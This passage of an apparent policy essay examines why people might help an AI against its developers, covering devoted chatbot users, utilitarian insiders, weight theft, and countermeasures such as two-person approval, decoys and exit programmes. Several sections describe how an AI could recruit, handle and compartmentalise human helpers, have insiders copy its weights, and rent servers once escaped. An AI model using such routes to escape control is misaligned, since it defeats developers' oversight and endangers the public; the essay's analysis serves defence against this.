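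People who want AI to replace humanity are more discreet. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "worthy successor". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and the reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people hold such views but that those who do have great influence.

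Speaking openly can harm their careers. Michael Druggan, who worked at xAI, posted views of this kind and soon afterwards announced that he had lost the job over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". But wanting AI to inherit the world is different from helping an AI against its developers, because someone who thinks their employer is already building humanity's successor can further that goal by doing their ordinary job.

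Insiders at AI companies have stolen and destroyed things for more familiar reasons than helping an AI. According to the US Department of Justice, a Google engineer named Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that a former researcher took secrets to a rival. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) reports that a Beijing engineer went to prison for deleting 89 terabytes of AI models and training data to free up server space for himself.

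The lack of known believers among these insiders is weak evidence that there will be none. Chatbots that people could grow attached to have been widely used for only a few years. A successful thief might also go undetected, and a company might deal with a case quietly. Without known cases, though, nobody can compare how committed and paid insiders at AI companies have responded to the same threat, as researchers have done with hijackers.

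### Loyalty to an AI and agreement with its aims

People might side with an AI because they agree with its aims or because they care about the AI itself. Arguably, those who care about the AI itself would be its most dangerous human allies. Someone who agrees with the aims may leave if the aims change, but someone who loves the AI might support a plan that makes no sense to them, much as a parent might hide a guilty child from the police. Such loyalty could become common if people grow up with an AI that advises and comforts them. These supporters would also be hard to find, because they might have nothing in common except their affection for the AI. The AI would know about their private lives and could pick out the few with useful access. A shutdown system that depended on one of those people would fail if that person refused to use it.

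Affection for an AI might not extend to support for its plans. Of the posts Wu studied that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, and 31% mentioned the style and quality of its replies. People who love the way a model talks may feel betrayed when it starts to talk differently. If GPT-4o asked a user who had relied on it for comfort to help disable a power station, the user might decide that something had gone wrong with it. Most people also refuse some requests from friends they love. Nobody has estimated how many users would agree to such a request, or how many of those have access to anything important.

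People loyal to an AI itself, if they exist, would probably be more useful to it than the believers who have spied or fought for human causes. Whittaker Chambers turned against his Soviet handlers partly because he no longer believed in the cause they served. Someone loyal to the AI itself would have no separate principle by which to judge its orders. This is an inference, however, and such loyalty could be fragile. According to Lopez, users who broke away from their personas most often did so after the chatbot told too blatant a lie. A person devoted to an AI could lose both their trust and their cause at once, whereas someone who stops trusting a human handler may still believe in the cause.

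### Utilitarians at AI companies

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns about people who agree with an aim and calls their influence on AI development an "insider threat". It criticises *total utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all sentient beings, with no preference for humans. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory would favour giving the resources to AIs. The essay cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom about "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with a great capacity for wellbeing. It attributes to Shulman and Bostrom a compromise in which these minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%.

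According to the essay, utilitarian employees could be dangerous even if none of them wants humans to die out. If the public votes to keep people in charge of AI, employees who believe this will prevent an enormous amount of future happiness might release an AI that they think has better values, accepting some risk of extinction. The essay also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly 10% of people who work in the field would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive.

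Some effective altruists, whose movement includes many utilitarians, took the essay seriously. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on one of their forums, calls it well informed and says effective altruists need to have an answer ready.

Utilitarians have several answers. Many utilitarians work on preventing human extinction. They may doubt that AIs can feel anything, or fear that AIs would suffer. Helping a misaligned AI would also be a poor way to maximise happiness, because the AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have. And a conclusion can be right even if most people find it appalling, since slave owners would have been appalled by the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally.

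These replies also suggest how utilitarians might differ from other believers. Suppose a utilitarian engineer thinks a world run by a particular AI would be either 100 units better or 100 units worse than one run by people, and gives the good outcome a 55% chance. Freeing the AI is worth 10 units on average. If new evidence that the AI is misaligned lowers that chance to 45%, freeing it is worth minus 10 units, and the engineer should help prevent its release. A devoted actor, who treats a value as beyond calculation, might not change sides so easily. But a utilitarian who counts trillions of future minds could see a prison sentence as negligible as long as the average stays above zero. This is a deduction from utilitarian theory, not an observation of what utilitarians do.

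Critch's figures are one person's estimates of what people are comfortable with, not of what they would do. In a company of 5,000 employees, 15% would be 750 people, so if such views often led to theft or sabotage, there should have been cases by now. The essay doesn't name a utilitarian who has committed either. It mentions Druggan, who had expressed the other view, that AI should take over because it is fitter to survive.

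### An AI as cause, recruiter and handler

Ana Montes served a cause, but other people had to recruit and handle her. An AI could be the cause, the recruiter and the handler for very many people at once.

Investigators have caught some spies through somebody on the receiving side, such as an officer who defected and named them. An engineer whose handler is an AI has no officer abroad who could do this, and does not need to travel to a meeting or collect money. How much safer this makes the engineer depends on what records the conversations leave.

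An AI that handles many people also has to keep its stories consistent. Lopez found users who were upset that insights they had reached with their chatbot were appearing elsewhere, and who thought someone had copied or stolen them. An AI that told a thousand people that each was its only friend would risk some of them comparing what it had told them. A human spymaster can keep agents apart more easily, because they are fewer and don't usually post about their work.

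Being able to reach many people is less useful when very few of them have access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI talks to 200 million people and that one in 100,000 would break the law for it. It would have 2,000 willing helpers. But at the same rate, the expected number of helpers among a company's 5,000 employees is 0.05. To expect even one, the rate among employees would have to be 20 times higher. It might be, since people who choose to work on AI may care about it more than most, but they also know better how the models work. Wu recounts that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon.

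The 2,000 people without access could still rent a server, open an account or sign a lease. Those tasks would matter most to an AI that could copy its own weights without an insider and needed somewhere to run. It is also an inference that, in that case, the most important believer might be someone the AI company had never employed and so could not threaten to fire.

### Whether an AI could create commitment

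A recruiter can look for people who already believe, as Cuba did with Montes, or try to convert people who don't. AI systems are good at changing opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI models competed against human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The humans could win up to £1,000. The AI models won on every issue, and coaching the debaters did not close the gap. The debaters matched the AI only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person, which cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

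Ordinary use gives a chatbot fewer opportunities to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot. For some, it argued against their view of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

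| Study | What people experienced | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with an AI about a policy | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with a human about a policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with an AI about giving to charity | 21 pence more from a £1 bonus | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |
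| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.05 points on a five-point scale | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.49 points on a five-point scale | Not measured |

The two studies measured changes of opinion and small gifts. Neither tested whether people would accept losing a job or spending years in prison, as a committed helper might have to. The effects also faded, so an engineer who agreed to copy an AI's weights might lose interest before getting the chance, though copying a file would not require the conviction to last ten months.

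Velez and colleagues found no sign that repeated contact with a chatbot builds commitment where a single conversation does not. The chatbot's effect did not grow from week to week, and people whose habits gave it more openings to argue were no more persuaded than others. But four in ten people never saw the subject come up, and the rest usually saw only a few sentences about it. The result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening about the chatbot's own feelings, since it would have many more chances to persuade them.

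The published averages also do not rule out a few large and lasting conversions, which are what a recruiter cares about. An average shift of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about two points, or that one person in 50 moved by 95 and nobody else moved. In addition, the persuader in these experiments was either a stranger or a chatbot that people had known for a few months at most. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader has a relationship with.

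Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were also more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, but a recruiter who makes many people slightly suspicious in order to win over one may still be reported.

The persona users and the GPT-4o campaigners are better evidence that long contact with an AI can lead to something like devotion, but it is hard to know how much of that the AI caused. Lopez found that the users most likely to be affected took psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, brain injury or neurodivergent condition, or were already interested in mysticism. So an AI may be better at finding and encouraging people who are ready to believe than at converting an indifferent engineer. This is an inference from two kinds of evidence, neither of which concerned insiders.

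### Comrades and a common enemy

The devoted actors in Atran's studies were usually bonded to friends, fellow fighters or a nation under threat. A person alone with a chatbot has no comrades who would go to prison if betrayed, and no family history of war with the developer. If the same psychology applies, most people devoted to an AI should be less willing to suffer for it than the fighters in Iraq were for their causes. They would be more like the Moroccans who held a value sacred but weren't bonded to a group, who on average were unwilling to go to jail for that value.

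This could change, because the people in a movement can become a group with a shared history, and GPT-4o users had at least begun to. Some called themselves a family. They also shared a grievance against OpenAI, which had removed GPT-4o, brought it back, diverted some of their conversations to other models and then removed it again. The most common theme in the posts that Wu collected was OpenAI's conduct and whether users could trust it, slightly ahead of people's own experiences with the model.

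A person might also feel as closely bonded to an AI as a soldier does to a unit. The experiments measured only bonds with people and countries, so it is unknown whether a bond with an AI would make anyone more willing to accept prison.

### Records of conversations, and models that change

Montes took care to leave few traces at work, and people who do reveal their intentions usually tell friends, who may say nothing. But someone whose handler is a commercial chatbot may leave a written record of the whole relationship, including the plan, on the servers of the company they intend to rob. Providers can search such records on a large scale. Velez and colleagues report that Anthropic, for example, analysed 250,000 American conversations from a single week in September 2026 to see how often people discussed politics. That was a statistical analysis designed to protect privacy, and it doesn't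 show that a company would notice one engineer's plan.

A careful helper could avoid this by running a model on their own computer. That would work for someone who believes in AI in general, or who is devoted to a persona that can move to a freely available model, but not for someone devoted to a model whose weights only the company holds, at least until those weights are stolen.

The company can also change or withdraw the AI people are devoted to, which no government could do to Islam or Basque independence. It doesn't have to announce the change. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

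It is uncertain how withdrawing a model affects people's devotion to it. Lopez noticed that activity around the personas declined in August 2025 and thinks the removal of GPT-4o was the likely reason. But the model was back within days, so something else may have contributed. The removal also started the campaign to save the model. Posts peaked around its final retirement in February 2026 and then declined gradually, though Wu's data stop at the end of March. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model for themselves.

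*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that users' attachment to a model is a safety problem because it can lead them to oppose its retirement. So far, that opposition has been lawful. If an engineer with access to the weights learned that a model they loved would disappear in two weeks, they would have both a deadline and a way to prevent the loss. Nothing in the public record shows how such a person would behave.

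Withdrawal would have less effect on people who believe in AI rights, or in AI as humanity's successor, because their cause does not depend on one model. They could even sacrifice one AI for the sake of others. These believers are closer to the political spies and militants, so the findings about those groups probably apply better to them than to someone who misses a companion.

Cuba could not have freed Montes from an American prison by force, whereas a helper might expect a victorious AI to cancel the sentence.

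### Workers who do not know whom they serve

Spymasters have often used people who did not know whom they were working for, but an AI agent can hire such people by the hour on a public website. Krook compares this to a heist film in which the mastermind gives each member one task and is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan. Workers who know only their own task cannot reveal the plan or judge its purpose by their principles. For errands, they would usually suit an AI better than believers, who want to know what they are part of and may tell others.

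Some jobs would still call for a believer, such as those that need access, judgement when something goes wrong, or a way to pay workers. Krook points out that an agent can hire people only if a user gives it a payment card or the login details for an account, and investigators may be able to trace the payment back to that user. A believer could supply the card knowingly and keep quiet about it. An AI might therefore need only one or two committed helpers, with hired strangers doing most of the visible work. If the police stopped a courier delivering computer parts to a rented building, the courier could give them the address but not tell them what the parts were for.

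## What can stop a committed helper when threats do not

A company can stop a committed helper by arranging its systems so that no single person can do much damage. These limits work whatever the helper believes, but they can't obstruct people outside the company, and they don't make a believer want to stop. Other measures try to change what the helper wants by offering a way out, a way to object or some recognition of the cause, though the evidence for them is much weaker.

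### Limits on access

A need-to-know rule limits employees to what their own work requires, and two-person approval requires a colleague's agreement before anyone carries out a sensitive act, such as opening the file that holds a model's weights. Both rules make a helper less likely to succeed, which can deter a believer who would accept prison. They also obstruct paid and coerced helpers, without the company having to find out who believes what.

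In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights. Several would hinder an engineer who wanted to copy the weights to an outside server.

| Control | What it would prevent or slow down |
|---|---|
| A second employee must approve access to weights | Opening the file alone |
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Copying several terabytes quickly |
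| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Installing a copying tool |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Saving the weights to a private account |
| Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks | Using a work login from home |

Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. At one gigabit per second, copying them takes about four and a half hours. At ten megabits per second it takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

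How much two-person approval helps depends on how often the second person refuses. In the earlier example, the engineer valued the AI's freedom at $4 million, gave the theft an even chance of success and faced an expected penalty of $300,000. If colleagues approve one in five such requests, the chance of success falls from 50% to 10%. The expected benefit is then $400,000, which still exceeds the penalty, so the engineer goes ahead. Colleagues would have to refuse more than 85% of these requests to make giving up the better choice for the engineer, unless a refusal also made punishment more likely.

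Most bad approvals would probably come from busy colleagues rather than accomplices. Nick Catrantzos, a security expert whose work Charney and Irvin describe, thinks insiders operate in the "dark corners" between security staff and colleagues who feel that security is someone else's job. He wants to make ordinary colleagues part of the defence, an approach that doesn't depend on the insider's motive. A believer who can choose the approver will ask a friend, but one who is assigned an approver at random has to trick or recruit a stranger, who may report them.

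Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 also included decoys such as fake model weights. A decoy can expose a thief who opens it. It could also discourage a believer who knows that decoys exist and might not want to risk prison for a worthless file.

Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer write in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that access controls are "never watertight" and that a determined insider can often get round them. Employees also accumulate access as they change jobs, because nobody cancels their old permissions. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on the nature and origins of insider risk "flimsy". The case for access limits therefore rests more on how they work than on trials that measured how many thefts they prevented.

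### What Anthropic has promised about insiders

Anthropic's security commitments exclude the people best placed to steal its model weights. In May 2025, the company introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists protecting weights from theft as one of their two aims. The same month, according to its change log, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the security standard had to withstand. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

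The February 2026 risk report kept the exclusion. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition is based on a person's job rather than their skill, and it includes the engineer. The engineer would still need a colleague's approval and face limits on outgoing data. But Anthropic does not claim that these controls would be enough, and says that defending against such people requires more investment in security than it has made so far.

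Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI can greatly speed up AI research, developers should make a strong case that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone up to the chief executive. Otherwise, a leader who believed in an AI's cause could approve its release. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to the standard unless other developers do the same.

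Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. Broader security improvements are due by July 2027. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the security improvements may come after the systems they are meant to protect.

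Tighter limits slow down everyone's work. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could cut its most sensitive systems off from other networks within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had mostly put off the matching physical security. Constant recording also reduces trust, particularly if employees suspect that they are being monitored for worrying opinions as well as worrying behaviour.

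Access limits also have to cover people who are not employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any model weights. The contractors' motives are not public, but someone acting out of conviction could have used the same flaw. Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so some people able to interfere with it may work for other companies.

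None of these controls affects a person who rents a server for an AI that has already escaped. The nearest equivalent would be for the server's owner to check who is renting it and why.

### Programmes for leaving extremist groups

Exit programmes try to change a person's decision to continue. The best known began in Norway, Sweden and Germany between 1997 and 2000 to help people leave neo-Nazi groups. They typically offer help with housing, work and safety, and someone to talk to, often a former member. This approach is nearly the opposite of a threat. Members of a close group may stay because they would lose their friends and income by leaving, and a programme reduces that loss.

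Such programmes often point to how few of their clients return to extremism. That is weak evidence, because people convicted of terrorism rarely reoffend anyway, and people who ask for help have usually already begun to leave. If 5% would reoffend without help and a programme halved this, a study would need about 900 people in the programme and 900 similar people outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few countries have that many cases.

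Changes in attitude are easier to measure. In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, Webber and colleagues (2018) studied former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that Sri Lanka defeated in 2009. They compared detainees in a full rehabilitation programme with others who received a minimal version, but did not assign people to the two groups at random. Those in the full programme expressed less extreme views after a year. However, detainees had a reason to give moderate answers, and their organisation no longer existed, which may have made its cause easier to give up.

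Nobody has tested an exit programme for people who help an AI, but it would suit some of them better than others. A person who has run a server for two years, and whose friends all belong to the same online movement, might need help leaving. An engineer with a good job and an ordinary social life wouldn't need help finding a new flat or new friends. Someone whose closest relationship is with the AI would lose that relationship by leaving, and a mentor who had once felt the same way might help.

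### An office for spies who want to stop

David Charney, a psychiatrist who has treated many American intelligence employees, wants the US government to offer spies a way out through a proposed National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, or NOIR. According to NOIR's *The Challenges and a New Solution*, published by the non-profit that promotes the idea, the offer would be open only to spies who turned themselves in before anyone had identified them. They would avoid prison but face other punishments. Stein's *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back With Promise of No Jail* (2019) lists some of these: confiscation of their earnings, heavy fines, lifelong monitoring of their finances and perhaps a new identity under strict watch.

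Charney argues that spies end up in the same state of mind whatever made them start. A defector from the other side might name them at any moment. They can't safely resign from the service they spy for, and confessing to their own side means prison. So they carry on, and the damage grows each year. He proposes that the government give up long sentences for spies who turn themselves in, in return for an earlier end to the spying and a full account of what they passed on.

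Charney bases this mainly on three convicted spies: Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts of the FBI, and Brian Regan, an Air Force sergeant who tried to sell documents to China, Iraq and Libya. He could visit each of them for up to two hours a week over a year while working for their defence. None of them clearly spied out of conviction. Intelligence veterans told Stein that ideological spies would probably ignore the offer. Charney replied that such spies are human beings too, and that one has to look at their deeper psychology.

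Ana Montes, who defended her spying even after her arrest, fits the veterans' view. The government's interviews with 30 imprisoned spies partly support Charney. Charney and Irvin report that the spies' excitement faded and their stress grew, but that fear of punishment kept them from quitting. However, these spies showed no remorse until after their arrest, so an offer of safety might attract people who are exhausted, whether or not they are sorry.

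A promise of safety is more likely to work on believers who have lost their faith. It might have brought Whittaker Chambers or Elizabeth Bentley to the authorities sooner. Charney's office could be useful without changing anyone's beliefs if some spies change their own minds and stay quiet only because they fear prison.

Several former officials dislike the idea. Mike Rochford, who used to catch spies for the FBI, called it absurd in a country under the rule of law. Kevin Hulbert, formerly of the CIA, compared it to offering serial killers an amnesty if they agreed to stop. An anonymous former counterintelligence official warned that people would sell secrets, get rich and pull out if things went badly. But Frank Figliuzzi, who once ran FBI counterintelligence, said Charney had answered nearly all his objections. NOIR concedes that the offer might weaken deterrence somewhat.

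Confiscating a spy's earnings reduces the temptation to spy for money, but it does not deter a believer who was never paid. Offering leniency for confessions could even make theft less risky for an engineer who wants to free an AI, because the engineer could release a copy and then confess to avoid prison. A government could prevent this by promising leniency only when the confession allows investigators to find and shut down the copy. The engineer would then have to give up the AI's freedom to receive leniency, which only someone who had changed their mind would want to do.

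Timing also limits what the offer can achieve. Montes spied for nearly 17 years, so an early exit could have prevented a great deal of harm. But a stolen copy of an AI's weights can do its damage within days, and by the time the thief has doubts, there may be several copies in places the thief doesn't know about.

### Ways to object openly

People with a cause may prefer a lawful way to pursue it if they think that way might work. An internal reporting channel offers one, and protection from retaliation makes it less risky to use. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of the policy to a choice of recipients, with or without giving their names. It promises to protect them from retaliation and to update its board on the reports every quarter. It also says that its agreements with employees will not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In March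 2026 it published new rules that let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

But these protections are for people who worry about what AI might do to humanity. An engineer who worries about how the company treats its AI has no obvious breach to report, because the policy is about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, has a similar gap because it protects certain employees who report dangers that could be catastrophic for the public, which don't include an AI's captivity. A company could close the gap by accepting complaints about the treatment of its models and having someone with real authority answer them.

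It is unclear whether a channel for complaints would prevent secret action. Montes openly disagreed with US policy and spied anyway. Blake Lemoine went public after Google's executives dismissed his concerns about its chatbot. His case suggests that a complaint gives a company some warning, but that dismissing it may not end the matter. If believers learn from the channel only that nobody will act, theft may seem more justified to them.

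Public resignation is another outlet, and might be enough for an engineer who only wants to have made an effort. WDBO, a local broadcaster, reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither the company nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. Such a resignation can embarrass the company, but it also ends the researcher's access to its systems.

The main drawback for a company is that it has to listen to criticism it may think is foolish, and sometimes act on it. It also has to resist treating people who complain as suspects, because that would have the same faults as screening employees for their beliefs.

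### Recognising that an AI might matter

A company can also make a gesture towards the cause itself. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it had already promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

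Both steps could help prevent theft, although the company did not present them that way. The promise to keep old weights is the more concrete of the two. An engineer who trusts it has no need to rescue a model before the company retires it, but users still lose access.

The ban is closer to the symbolic concessions that, in experiments, made some Israelis and Palestinians less hostile to a peace deal. A believer may conclude that the company takes the question seriously and that patience will achieve more than crime. But the comparison is loose, because in those experiments the other side gave up a claim or admitted a wrong. This ban mainly restricts customers, and Anthropic gives up little and grants an AI no freedom. A believer could also take the ban as proof that even the developer suspects its models can suffer, and feel more entitled to rescue one.

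Nobody has tested which reaction is more common. Researchers could recruit people devoted to AI systems, show a random half of them an announcement like Anthropic's, and then ask everyone how they feel about lawful protest, leaks and theft. The answers would only be about hypothetical acts, but they might show whether the announcement makes people more accepting of leaks and theft.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to measures of this kind because of how the models will behave, not because the measures would embolden their human supporters. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he considers protecting models' welfare "very dangerous", because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will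 be very hard to control.

If he is right, a gesture that calmed people could still make an AI more likely to resist its developers, and so to seek human help. A company might reduce this risk by addressing its rules to users and leaving them out of what it teaches the model, though a later model's training data could still include accounts of them. A company that agrees with Suleyman about consciousness would also find it hard to make such a gesture sincerely, and believers may well notice insincerity.

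### What heavier sentences can still do

Longer sentences still help deter people with weaker motives. Suppose the chance of punishment is 6% and a government doubles the penalty from $2 million to $4 million. The expected penalty rises from $120,000 to $240,000, which is enough to deter a paid helper who gets $200,000 in advance and a mild sympathiser whose expected benefit is $150,000. It does not deter the engineer who expects a benefit of $2 million. The actual deterrent effect would probably be smaller, because real offenders respond only weakly to longer sentences.

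Severe penalties can also make a way out more attractive. NOIR recommends that spies caught in the usual way face punishments at least as harsh as today's, so that the pressure drives spies towards the one way out. It also notes that once a spy has a life sentence, the government has little left to offer for full cooperation. A prosecutor who wants to know where a stolen copy of an AI is running needs something to offer, which is a reason to allow sentences below the maximum.

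Prison also keeps people who are caught from continuing to help, whatever they believe. It adds less against an insider, because dismissal already ends their access to the weights and imprisoning them does not recover a copy that is running elsewhere. Prison is more useful against a believer who rents servers for an AI, because they could otherwise rent new ones the day after the police shut down the old ones.
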